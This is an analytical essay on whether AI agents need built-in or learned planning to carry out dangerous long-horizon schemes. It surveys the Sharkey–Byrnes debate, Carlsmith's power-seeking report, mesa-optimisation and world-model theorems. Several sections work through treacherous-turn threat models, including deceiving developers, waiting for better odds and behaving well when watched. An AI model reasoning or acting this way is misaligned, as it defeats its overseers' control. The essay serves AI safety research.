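# Built-in or learned planning: what dangerous long-horizon behaviour in AI agents requires

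## The dispute and the terms it turns on

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action, at the time of acting, by forming possible courses of action and judging their predicted consequences. A chess program that works through its opponent's replies before it moves is planning. Programmers have written such procedures into software since the early decades of the field, and a system that contains one has a built-in planner. More recently, researchers have asked whether learned planning is possible, meaning that a neural network comes to plan through training alone, with no planning procedure in its code.

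The difference matters for the safety of AI agents, systems that act over many steps to bring about an outcome. Much of the worry about such agents is that they might carry out long schemes against the wishes of the people who run them. The usual example is the treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well while it is weak or watched, in order to pursue other aims once it can succeed. If only a built-in planner can support such a scheme, developers can check the source code for a planner and leave it out. But if ordinary training can produce the same ability, the absence of a planner in the source code doesn't show that an agent is safe.

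### The exchange between Sharkey and Byrnes

Two researchers exchanged opposing views in February 2023, prompted by *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by Lee Sharkey for the AI safety company Conjecture. Most of the post argues that agents that learn from reward under ordinary conditions tend to acquire a learning procedure of their own, which runs inside the trained network. This is a case of learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation, where a trained network itself runs a search or learning procedure. Sharkey did not think this was dangerous in itself, but he worried about planning, which he expected to emerge as such agents grew larger and thought had probably emerged already in a weak sense. As evidence, he cited the behaviour of some game-playing agents, an analogy with the human brain and a theoretical argument. He found the theoretical argument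 the most convincing, but called all of the evidence "only weak indications".

Steven Byrnes, who studies how people might build brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), answered in the comments. He restated the worry as a story about a "Future Company X", whose engineers write a system with no planning in the source code. They reason that wiping out humanity takes planning, so it does not matter much if the system's aims are wrong. Planning then emerges anyway and humanity dies. Byrnes agreed that nobody should make unjustified claims about what a model cannot do, but he had a "hunch" that the engineers would probably be right. He expected future AGI to have a "human-written affordance for planning", meaning one that programmers build in deliberately. He thought systems without one would not manage treacherous turns, even though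 some planning does emerge in them.

He conceded that he could not prove the hunch, and that in principle a learning process with no planner in its code might well produce agents capable of a treacherous turn, since evolution produced humans.

Byrnes also considered whether a learned planner might acquire a strange and dangerous goal. He guessed that an agent without a human-written affordance would work too poorly to build a sophisticated planner inside itself. An agent with the affordance could build a dangerous second planner, but this would be a mistake on the agent's part, much as humans might accidentally make a misaligned AGI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended). As remedies, he suggested having the agent read about the alignment problem and making it more risk-averse.

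Sharkey leaned the other way, though he said he held the view lightly. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit computing power have tended to overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. By the same logic, a learned planning algorithm might be far better than a hand-written one. Byrnes replied that he expected the learned one to be far worse, for reasons he had set out elsewhere. Sharkey also imagined an intermediate case, in which developers give an agent a strong inductive bias towards planning (a design that makes planning easier to learn than other solutions) but do not force it to plan, and it learns to plan anyway.

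Both men presented their views as hunches. They agreed that training can produce some planning, but disagreed about how good that planning gets and what kind of system people will end up building.

### Policies, models and search

Both positions use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to collect more reward in future. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In present systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights.

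In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man program trained in this way, which involves two algorithms. The inner one is the policy, which takes in pixels and outputs moves. The outer one is the learning algorithm, which edits the policy so that it tends to play better over time. Human evolution has the same structure, with the brain as the inner algorithm and natural selection as the outer. Natural selection contains no planning procedure, yet it produced brains that plan, so an outer algorithm can create a planner that no one designed. The example of evolution does not show whether engineers can get the same result with the computing power and time they have.

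A world model is a representation that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. Reinforcement learning is model-based if the code includes an explicit world model and model-free if it does not. A model-free policy goes directly from the present situation to an action. A model-based agent also has a function that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. By applying this function repeatedly to a sequence of actions, the agent obtains an imagined future. It can score that future by adding the rewards it expects along the way to an estimate of how good the final situation is, and then take the first action of the best-scoring sequence.

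The label "model-free" describes the code the programmers wrote, not what the network has learned to represent, so a model-free agent could still have learned to plan.

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million different sequences of six actions. Tree search is the family of procedures that explore these branching futures, and the better ones do so selectively. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program starts from the current position and follows a line of moves that looks promising or that it has hardly explored. It adds a new position at the end of the line, estimates how good that position is, and uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. After many repetitions, it plays the move that has come out best, commonly the one it visited most. An engineer can make the program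 search for longer by raising the number of repetitions, without retraining anything.

MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games, works this way. It is a clear case of a built-in planner, even though the network learns the model of the game and learns to judge which positions are good. Humans wrote the procedure that uses this knowledge. Byrnes is therefore not claiming that planning requires hand-written knowledge of the world.

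### What counts as planning

If planning meant consulting an explicit world model, a model-free agent could not plan by definition and there would be nothing to investigate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, met this difficulty with a looser characterisation. They took a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and set three conditions for an agent to count as planning:

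- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

The characterisation covers only planning at the moment of decision, however the agent makes its predictions. Some algorithms use a world model to generate extra practice during training, but the trained agent then acts without consulting it and so does not plan in this sense.

An agent that has to push a box across a warehouse meets the first condition if it internally represents a route it has not yet taken. It meets the second if it can reject that route because a wall would block the box four moves later. It meets the third if changing the internal plan would make it push the box somewhere else. The third condition is needed because a language model may well write an excellent business plan when prompted for one, without using that plan to choose what it does next. *Is Power-Seeking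 AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) excludes the same case from its own definition.

The conditions concern what happens inside the agent, which makes them harder to check than behaviour. An agent may avoid dead ends because it foresees them, or because it learned many rules of thumb in training that happen to lead it away from them. Its behaviour can look the same in either case as long as the situations resemble those in training. This is why Sharkey called the behavioural evidence of 2023 weak, and why Bush and colleagues looked inside a network.

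Researchers describe planning in people in a similar way. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that good decisions in real environments often require mentally simulating the outcomes of the available actions, and that decision tree search has become the main computational framework for modelling how humans do this. So tree search is both an algorithm that engineers write and a description of something brains do without anyone having programmed it.

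### Which planning is dangerous

In an April 2021 report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith examined the case that AI systems might take power from humanity. One of the properties he required of a dangerous system was "agentic planning", which meant making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His typical examples were a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out how to cut down a tree safely. The system could use any algorithm, provided it did something close enough to this that one could predict its behaviour by assuming it was planning. Carlsmith counted MuZero and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, and ruled out thermostats. He was unsure about AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, because he could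 not tell how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

In December 2021 Carlsmith published outside comments as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, wanted more clarity about the role of planning in the argument, and he and Carlsmith discussed it further in the exchange that followed. Garfinkel thought that differing ideas of planning might be an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk.

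His example was AlphaGo with and without its tree search. With the search, the program simulates the implications of different moves to reach a better decision. Without it, a trained network takes in the board position and outputs a move in a single pass. Given enough training, the bare network might play as well as a person, but Garfinkel did not think it would be doing what a person does. A human player can keep finding better moves by imagining games that have never happened, without learning anything new from outside, whereas the bare network has no way to use extra time on a move.

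Garfinkel allowed that, on a looser conception of planning, the bare network might plan too if one pass through its layers amounted to something like a search. He doubted that this happens in practice, because planning tends to take many sequential steps and each layer supplies only one. He had in mind a network of eight layers, which seemed far too few. Another participant estimated that people think at about 100 sequential steps a second, often for minutes, so a single decision can take thousands of steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also reviewed the report, expected that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would end up running simulations inside a single pass, because the simplest circuit that scores highly would do so. Garfinkel said he would probably disagree. Another commenter doubted that depth was much of an obstacle, since a designer can run the same layers repeatedly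 and a little search already brings most of the benefit.

Carlsmith then tried to state the difference exactly, naming the two notions after the people who held them. "Joe-planning" happens when a system runs something like simulations and these help, in the right way, to determine its output. "Ben-planning" happens when a system runs something like simulations and its overall policy becomes different, and better, as a result. In his test for Ben-planning, the agent receives an input, simulates and answers, then receives the same input again. If the second answer can be better because of the thinking done for the first, the agent is Ben-planning.

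Garfinkel's own example, AlphaGo with search, can fail this test. It chooses better moves when it has more time to search, but if it then discards the search tree and doesn't update its weights, it will do no better the next time it sees the same board. The test therefore involves three abilities: choosing by predicted consequences, choosing better with more time, and keeping the improvement. An agent can have the first without the second, and the second without the third.

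Carlsmith granted that Ben-planning brings added risks, because a system that improves its policy without new data can change in ways its developers have had no chance to observe. But he thought Joe-planning was enough for the central worry, which rests on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. To act on this, an agent only has to work out, while modelling the world, that gaining power would serve its goal. Carlsmith imagined a series of Joe-planners, none of which had sought power, followed by a new one capable of more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, the new system finds that seizing power or deceiving its developers would serve its goal, and it does so without needing to improve its policy by reflection.

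This seems right but incomplete, and the three conditions of Bush and colleagues are also a version of the looser notion. Garfinkel's point still holds as a claim about how strong an agent's planning can be. An agent that can think for only a small, fixed number of steps has limited foresight, whether its planning is built in or learned. The key evidence for learned planning is therefore whether the agent makes better decisions when it has more computation at the time of acting, known as test-time compute.

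### Where planning can come from

Built-in and learned planning overlap, because human design enters at several points. Bush and colleagues studied a type of agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its designers wrote no search procedure or world model for it, but they gave it a memory laid out like the game board, where it could keep a plan, and several rounds of internal computation per move, in which it could revise that plan. This is close to the intermediate case that Sharkey imagined. Training can also push towards planning without any such design, by rewarding results that are hard to reach without foresight. Bush and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that acquired its reasoning abilities mainly through reinforcement learning and that corrects itself in its written reasoning. People also write the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools,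 memory and prompts and lets it act in a loop.

| Source of planning | What people write or choose | What training has to supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A search procedure | A sense of which moves and positions are good, and sometimes the world model | MuZero |
| Architecture | Memory, and repeated computation before each action | The predictions and the planning procedure | The DRC agent |
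| Training signal | Tasks and rewards that favour foresight | The predictions and the planning procedure, in a network of general design | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, stored notes and a loop that calls the model repeatedly | The ability to propose steps and judge them | A language model that works through a software task |

Many systems draw on more than one of these. The scaffold is hard to classify under Byrnes's phrase because it is human-written and helps a model to plan. The answer depends largely on what the software does. A loop that feeds the model's last output back to it, along with the results of its actions, contains no procedure for comparing possible futures, so if the system plans, the model does the planning. A program that requests ten candidate plans, has each one scored and carries out the highest-scoring one is a built-in planner, even if a language model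 does the scoring.

### What a treacherous turn demands

An agent can plan how to push boxes without being dangerous. A treacherous turn requires much more, starting with a world model that includes the people in charge of the agent. Carlsmith calls this strategic awareness. A system that has it can answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. It also uses those answers to make its plans. AlphaGo plans without strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

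The agent must then compare acting now with acting later. If it has a 2 per cent chance of success today and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, waiting is the better plan unless it values success in a year at less than a twentieth of success today. To work this out, the agent has to predict its own future opportunities and its overseers' reactions, and it needs a goal that extends that far ahead. While it waits, it has to behave well so that it can succeed later, and recognise when circumstances have changed. It gets little practice at recognising this, because a failed attempt would probably lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down.

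Long schemes are also hard to execute. If a scheme has a hundred steps and any slip ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed in about 90 per cent. In real schemes, an agent can do better if it can notice and repair its mistakes, but repair means planning again from an unforeseen position, which a stock of rules of thumb is unlikely to cover.

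Some harmful behaviour doesn't require planning. Carlsmith noted that training might instil crude habits that favour power, and a network could likewise learn to behave well whenever it detects certain signs of observation. Such an agent would mislead its observers without having planned to. But its habits would fit the situations that produced them and could fail in new ones, whereas the treacherous turn Byrnes had in mind has to work in a situation the agent has never met.

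### Three questions

The dispute involves three questions: whether planning can be learned at all, whether learned planning can become strong enough to be dangerous, and which kind of planning developers will use. In his comment, Byrnes grants that some planning is learned, doubts that it can support a treacherous turn, and predicts that AGI will have a planner that humans wrote. He could be right on one question and wrong on another. Proof that a small network plans its way through a puzzle is evidence on the first question but tells us little about the second. If every leading company adopted tree search, Byrnes would be right about the third, but the engineers of Future Company X could still be wrong to feel safe.

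## Theoretical arguments that training produces planning

Nobody has proved that ordinary training turns a network into a planner. Theorists have asked what a network needs to score well on varied tasks, and whether planning is the most efficient way to get it. Sharkey's argument starts a step earlier, with learning.

### Learning while acting

When an agent acquires a learning procedure of its own in the way Sharkey described, researchers call it meta-reinforcement learning, or RL². Even with its weights frozen, such an agent gets better at a new maze while it is walking through it. In his post for Conjecture, Sharkey gave four conditions under which this happens:

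- the agent's observations correlate with reward;
- its observations also correlate with its own past actions;
- it has a memory that persists through time;
- it trains on a distribution of tasks, not on a single fixed one.

If observations correlate with reward, the agent can learn to recognise when it is getting closer to something valuable. If it can also observe what its actions did, it can tell which of them brought it closer. A move that helps in one maze may hurt in another, so the agent has to represent which maze it is in to judge its moves. Memory lets it refine that representation as it gathers evidence. If the maze were always the same, the agent would not need to learn any of this, because a fixed sequence of moves would be enough.

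Sharkey argued that these are the default conditions of reinforcement learning. In most games and robotics tasks, the agent observes its surroundings and how its actions change them. Capable agents will usually have memory, because in most real tasks they can't observe the whole situation at once. An agent without internal memory can learn to use its surroundings as memory, though this is harder. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks, though a narrow one, if the agent starts from a random square. An agent that picks its moves partly at random also has to cope with the positions they lead to. Sharkey admitted that this last argument was "somewhat pedantic", and that it makes running a learning algorithm harder to distinguish from merely adapting during a task.

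The admission limits what the four conditions can establish. An agent that tries each corridor, remembers the dead ends and avoids them afterwards satisfies all four. It learns, but it never foresees a dead end it hasn't visited. Sharkey did not claim otherwise, and he used a separate argument to get from learning to planning.

### Averaging over possible worlds

The separate argument rests on a formula from work on meta-learning by Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2019). As Sharkey presents it, training pushes the policy of an RL² agent towards this distribution:

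P(aₜ | h) = ∫ P(aₜ | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

Here h is everything the agent has seen and done so far, aₜ is the best action now, and ψ stands for the hidden facts that distinguish this task from the others. The left side is the probability, given h, that a particular action is best. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability that the action is best under each possible value of ψ by the probability of that value given h, then adds the results. If the evidence gives a 70 per cent chance of a layout where the agent should turn left and a 30 per cent chance of one where it should turn right, then "left" gets 0.7 and "right" gets 0.3.

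When many facts are hidden, there are too many possible worlds to sum over. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over a few worlds drawn at random in proportion to their probability. Sharkey sketched how a network might do the same. It would consider a handful of likely worlds, work out the best action in each, and choose the action that does best across all of them. Predicting what different actions would lead to in a given world would generally help the network find the best action there. A network that does this is planning, because it compares actions by their predicted consequences.

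The formula does not require this method, however. Sharkey acknowledged that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average in parallel, without sampling a world or simulating an action. He claimed only that the structure of the objective suggests a pressure towards planning.

The formula also leaves out information gathering, which matters for long schemes. It averages how likely each action is to be the best one, rather than how well each action turns out. Suppose the maze has a lookout tower. An agent that already knew the layout would have no reason to climb it, so climbing is not the best action in any world and gets no weight in the average. But climbing may still be the best choice for an agent that doesn't know the layout. Training on reward favours the climb when the information is worth the detour, so it requires more foresight than the formula implies.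 This supports Sharkey's conclusion but makes the formula a less accurate description of what agents learn.

### Searching a maze or memorising it

A small maze illustrates the pressure towards planning. If it has 25 squares and 20 walls that can each be open or shut, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible layouts. An agent that relied on stored answers would need the right move for every square except the exit, in every layout, or about 25 million answers. At two bits each, enough to pick one of four directions, these would take up roughly six megabytes. A search routine can do the same job in a dozen or so lines of code. It spreads out from the agent's square through the open walls, one move at a time, until it reaches the exit, and then traces the route back. It examines at most 25 squares.

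Each additional uncertain wall would double the size of the table without changing the search routine. With 40 uncertain walls, there would be about a trillion layouts. The agent would also have to learn the stored answers during training. After training on 100,000 layouts, it would have seen fewer than one in ten of those in the 20-wall maze and would have no stored answer for the rest. Search therefore has an advantage when developers score the agent on new mazes, or when training favours solutions that need few weights.

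The advantage disappears in other circumstances. Three uncertain walls make only eight layouts, which are easy to memorise. A network with billions of weights could hold the six-megabyte table many times over, so even 20 walls need not lead to search if training covers enough of the layouts. Good shortcuts also make training less likely to produce search. In many mazes, an agent that keeps one hand on the wall will eventually get out without looking ahead. A reward for speed would penalise its long route, but a reward for just getting out would not.

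Real networks can learn thousands of partial rules that each cover many layouts, which is a middle option between a lookup table and a search. A routine that is short to write down may also be slow to run, and this is the basis of an efficiency objection to learned search. Training may also be unable to reach such a routine through small adjustments to the weights.

### Learned search and learned control

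Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) generalised this reasoning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and introduced the word mesa-optimisation. They count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

Whether training produces a system that searches for solutions depends partly on the task. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* contrasts tic-tac-toe with human survival in the savanna. Simple rules solve tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing, whereas survival seems to have benefited from it. The more varied the situations, the more training gains by finding one search procedure instead of tuning behaviour for each situation separately. A preference for compact solutions also favours search.

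For training to produce planning, the network must also be large enough to hold a search procedure, and training must be able to find it. An architecture can make this easier. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues saw behavioural signs of planning in agents whose architecture had weak biases of this kind. A penalty on computing time discourages learned search, because search is slow. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a built-in search to reduce the benefit of learning another one. If so, the pressure towards learned planning should be strongest in systems with hard tasks and no planner in the code, which Future Company X regards as safe.

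These conditions are difficult to test. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that researchers can interpret neural networks only to a limited extent. The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether a learned optimiser would be a module distinct from the rest of the network. A researcher who found no distinct search routine would not have ruled out planning.

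Abram Demski objected to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of optimisation, which covered only selection. In *Selection vs Control* he separated two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process, such as tree search, can examine many options and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts on the world as it goes and cannot go back and compare options. A controller need not represent its goal anywhere, so an observer may have to infer the goal from its behaviour. Demski thought both concepts were meaningful and did not want to reserve the word "optimisation" for either.

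The arguments from memory, varied tasks and reward apply to controllers at least as well as to searchers. A network could become very good at steering towards a goal through constant small corrections, without ever comparing possible futures. It is unclear how far this could go, since a sophisticated controller can also use a model of the world. But a controller without foresight depends on feedback that arrives in time to correct a mistake. A treacherous turn provides very little such feedback, because the first failed attempt is likely to be the last. An agent that had learned only control could therefore do a great deal of harm in familiar situations but be poorly equipped for a treacherous turn.

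### What a competent agent must know

Another line of argument starts from what an agent can do and infers what it must contain. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour could do without internal representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem against this view. Their assumptions are as follows:

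- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern its changes stay fixed.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the workshop, then start the machine", or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
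- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

Under these assumptions, someone who can only observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is bounded:

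|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal: push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times, or push it 100 times and have it open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one option. A competent agent picks "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. As the observer raises k, the agent switches near 70, which tells the observer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

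In the door example, with a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Long horizons can also make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 1,001, the error is still at most 0.065. For rare events, the maximum error is smaller in absolute terms but can be very large relative to the probability itself, so an imperfect agent may contain very little information about them.

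Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must meet in its next step, its choices can't be used to derive useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities. A world model becomes necessary only when the agent pursues goals over several steps.

They also ran a small experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence assumption. The observer's method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at the rate in the theorem.

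### From containing a model to planning with it

"World model" is a loose term, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it strictly, to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. They say the policy contains this model, in the sense that one can reconstruct it from the agent's choices. They state that they have proved the model exists but have not proved that the agent uses it to plan.

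A system can satisfy the theorem without planning. A giant table that lists the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy it, and an observer could extract an excellent world model from the table. But the table never forms a course of action or predicts a consequence, so it does not plan by the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning does not by definition require a world model, because what a system knows is distinct from what it computes. To support the claim that training produces planning, the theorem must be combined with the maze argument, which gives a reason why a network of limited size would compute answers rather than store them.

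*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see everything and may act at random, and it also makes this gap clearer. The extension requires δ to be below one half, since an agent that flips a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also noticed that the test goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it again. An optimal agent can therefore move at random after its first action. Only the opening bet requires reasoning, and for that the agent needs knowledge of the odds and some arithmetic. An agent could pass every test in the proof with no ability to find a route. Cifuentes suggested that a penalty for taking too long might even make the result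 false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the requirement of competence on every goal to competence on average. This is more realistic, but it weakens the guarantee. Nayebi's bound on the average error has one term that shrinks as goals get longer and another that stays fixed, which depends on how far the agent's average performance falls short. If that shortfall is 10 per cent, the bound never drops below 0.1, however long the goals. For agents that see only part of their situation, Nayebi proved that good performance requires a memory that distinguishes between histories with different implications for the future.

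He also remarks that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. This matters for the treacherous turn, which requires the agent to have a model of its overseers. An agent trained only on mazes could satisfy every version of the theorem without representing any humans. An agent trained on human text, or on tasks that involve people, might well have acquired such a model, but showing this would require evidence other than the theorem.

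In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether any real agent meets the original assumption. They proved that if an agent chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, and is less than optimal, it will exceed any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. One therefore cannot assume uniform competence and then let the depth grow without limit. This does not refute Richens and colleagues, whose theorem concerns goals up to a chosen depth and whose proof uses only a small set of them.

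Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For the door, with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, their maximum error is about 0.03, less than half that of the original theorem. Their procedure checks the agent against the true probability, so it suits environments the tester already understands. The agent they describe knows only parts of its world. Whether it could carry out a hundred-step scheme depends on whether those parts include the few steps critical to the scheme's success.

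Both sides of the dispute can use the theorem. It supports Sharkey by showing that a broadly competent agent must learn about the world even if developers leave that knowledge out of the code. But Richens and colleagues drew a practical conclusion closer to Byrnes's prediction. They reasoned that if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers lose one of the main reasons to avoid explicit models, and might as well build systems that openly learn a model and plan with it.

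### Whether the Bitter Lesson favours learned planners

Sharkey cited the Bitter Lesson as a reason to doubt that a hand-written planner would be better than one produced by training. Sutton set out the lesson in a 2019 essay of that name, drawing on 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

"The Bitter Lesson" is hard to use against hand-written planners because Sutton names search, along with learning, as one of two general methods that keep improving with more computation. In chess, the winning methods relied on massive search. When a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the disappointed researchers were those who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, search again proved essential, together with learning from self-play. Hand-written tree search is therefore one of the essay's examples of success.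 MuZero fits the lesson well, since people wrote a general search procedure and training supplied all the knowledge about the game.

The lesson does count against planners that contain a human theory of how to plan, such as fixed rules for dividing a task into subgoals or a list of the options worth considering. Ordinary tree search has some of this theory built in too, since it assumes that someone can list the available moves and that the plan advances one move at a time. These assumptions suit a board game much better than a year-long business project, where nobody can list the possible moves and a useful plan may jump from "raise the money" to "hire a team" without simulating the days in between. Training might produce better ways to decide what to consider, in how much detail and for how long. Sharkey's guess is most plausible in open-ended settings like this, where the human-written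 parts of a planner fit badly.

A learned planner would still have to match one advantage of a human-written search, which can usually use extra computing time to make better decisions because its designers built it to. A network has to learn to use extra time, and it may learn this only for problems like those in training. Sutton's essay also describes what tends to win over decades, which is a poor guide to what a company will build in a given year. Byrnes could accept nearly all of the essay, because a developer who took Sutton's advice might write a short, general planning loop and leave everything inside it to training, which would produce an agent with a human-written affordance for planning.

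## Arguments that planning must be engineered

The Bitter Lesson leaves open whether people will design the planner or training will produce it. Byrnes gave reasons to expect human designers in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, two years before his exchange with Sharkey. Most of his reasons concern learning algorithms in general, and some apply to planning much better than others.

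Byrnes was arguing against a forecast with three parts:

- An automated search, such as gradient descent (which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors), finds the algorithm that ends up running.
- The search does the main design work, so the result could contain a tree search without its makers knowing.
- The finished algorithm is intelligent by itself and needs no further help from the process that made it.

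He expected AGI to lack at least one of these. He did not object to an automated search that tunes a few settings in a human design, or to a system that learns through a human-written rule for as long as it runs.

Byrnes thought AGI would likely resemble the human brain. Engineers would work out how something like the neocortex learns, write an algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and takes foresighted actions to earn reward, and attach a reward function of their own. He wrote that he had no idea which kind of development would make safe AGI easier to achieve.

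### Which algorithms people design

Byrnes first argued from history that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Even in AlphaStar, which combined many learning techniques, humans had written everything except perhaps the values of some settings. Engineers had also copied nature by design before. To build a machine with flapping wings, they studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding simulated animals for generations and keeping the best fliers.

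One commenter answered that machine learning is unlike other engineering because it already relies on massive automated search. Byrnes partly conceded the point, saying that roboticists probably wouldn't think of trying evolution even if it were the best way to design a flapping robot, but machine-learning researchers probably would.

He also explained the pattern by arguing that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are extremely complicated. A computer can run an image classifier thousands of times a second, and the classifier needs countless details about the shape and colour of trucks, for example. A learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing many versions takes a lot of computation. It also rests on a few general principles that people can work out without automated search.

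Tree search is similar, because it takes few lines of code and can take a long time to run. But searching a small maze takes a fraction of a second, so training can test the search millions of times. The argument applies more strongly to planners that must run for a long time before anyone can tell whether they work.

Another commenter accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man and ignoring the Bitter Lesson and research on evolving learning algorithms. The commenter was probably the writer Gwern Branwen, since a follow-up comment links to a section of his essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. The commenter cited Clune (2019), who argued in *AI-GAs* that learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. Clune proposed an algorithm that would learn how to produce general AI, including its architecture and learning algorithm.

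The commenter's most specific example was a 2021 paper by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps correcting its predictions of future reward. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately made their search space broad enough to include existing methods. The search produced one formula, which by his calculation contained at most 104 bits of information. He would probably have to write thousands of lines of ordinary code before he could run the resulting algorithm. The researchers could also explain why the formula made sense, so the search had not produced a learning algorithm that nobody understood.

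This reply is harder to apply to DiscoRL, a later system that discovers rules for reinforcement learning (Oh et al., 2025). In a commentary on the work, Lehman (2025) described the discovered algorithm as better than those designed by humans, including on some tasks it had never encountered. The rule is a trained network, so it is much harder to read than a short formula. In 2021 Byrnes found it telling that no such effort had produced state-of-the-art results, but DiscoRL now has. However, people still wrote the outer search and decided what information the rule would receive, and a better learning rule is not necessarily a planner.

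### Solving the problem twice

Byrnes then considered how an AGI would learn to understand unfamiliar subjects. If developers copied evolution closely, they would start the inner algorithm from scratch in each trial and run it long enough to build a common-sense model of the world, which he thought would take at least weeks or months. At one trial a month, ten years of successive trials would give 120 results. Parallel trials would give more, but Byrnes expected programmers to inspect each result and edit the algorithm themselves instead of waiting. He estimated that such a slow search could provide only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a learning algorithm designed by humans but not to invent one.

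Developers could save time by carrying knowledge over from one version to the next. Byrnes argued that they would then have to design the format in which the system stores its knowledge, which would again make humans the main designers.

Training could also give a network both a large stock of knowledge and the ability to add to it, which is the possibility closest to present language models. Byrnes raised two objections. The first is that the more a network already knows, the less reward it gains from learning. For example, if training rewards a network for answering a biology quiz after reading a textbook, the network can succeed either by learning from the book or by already knowing biology.

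The second objection is that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Their training procedure would have to build understanding in the network's weights. The network would then need a different procedure, which nobody had designed, to build understanding in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. Byrnes thought developers would find it easier to keep running the first procedure. He called this case probably the weakest link in that part of his argument.

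One commenter objected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, met Byrnes's own description of a learning algorithm, because it could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stayed fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learned in a sense, but doubted that it could keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas. A person can understand a "banana hat" at first sight by combining two familiar ideas, but he argued that nobody learns linear algebra that way, because it has too many new concepts that depend on each other.

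Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory and reading from it later. Byrnes contrasted this with how a bicycle mechanic has learned thousands of connected facts that come to mind when relevant. He said notes lack this structure, so they become harder to use as they pile up. Shah still saw no reason why the system had to edit its weights. They agreed that this was a crux, but neither had an experiment to settle it.

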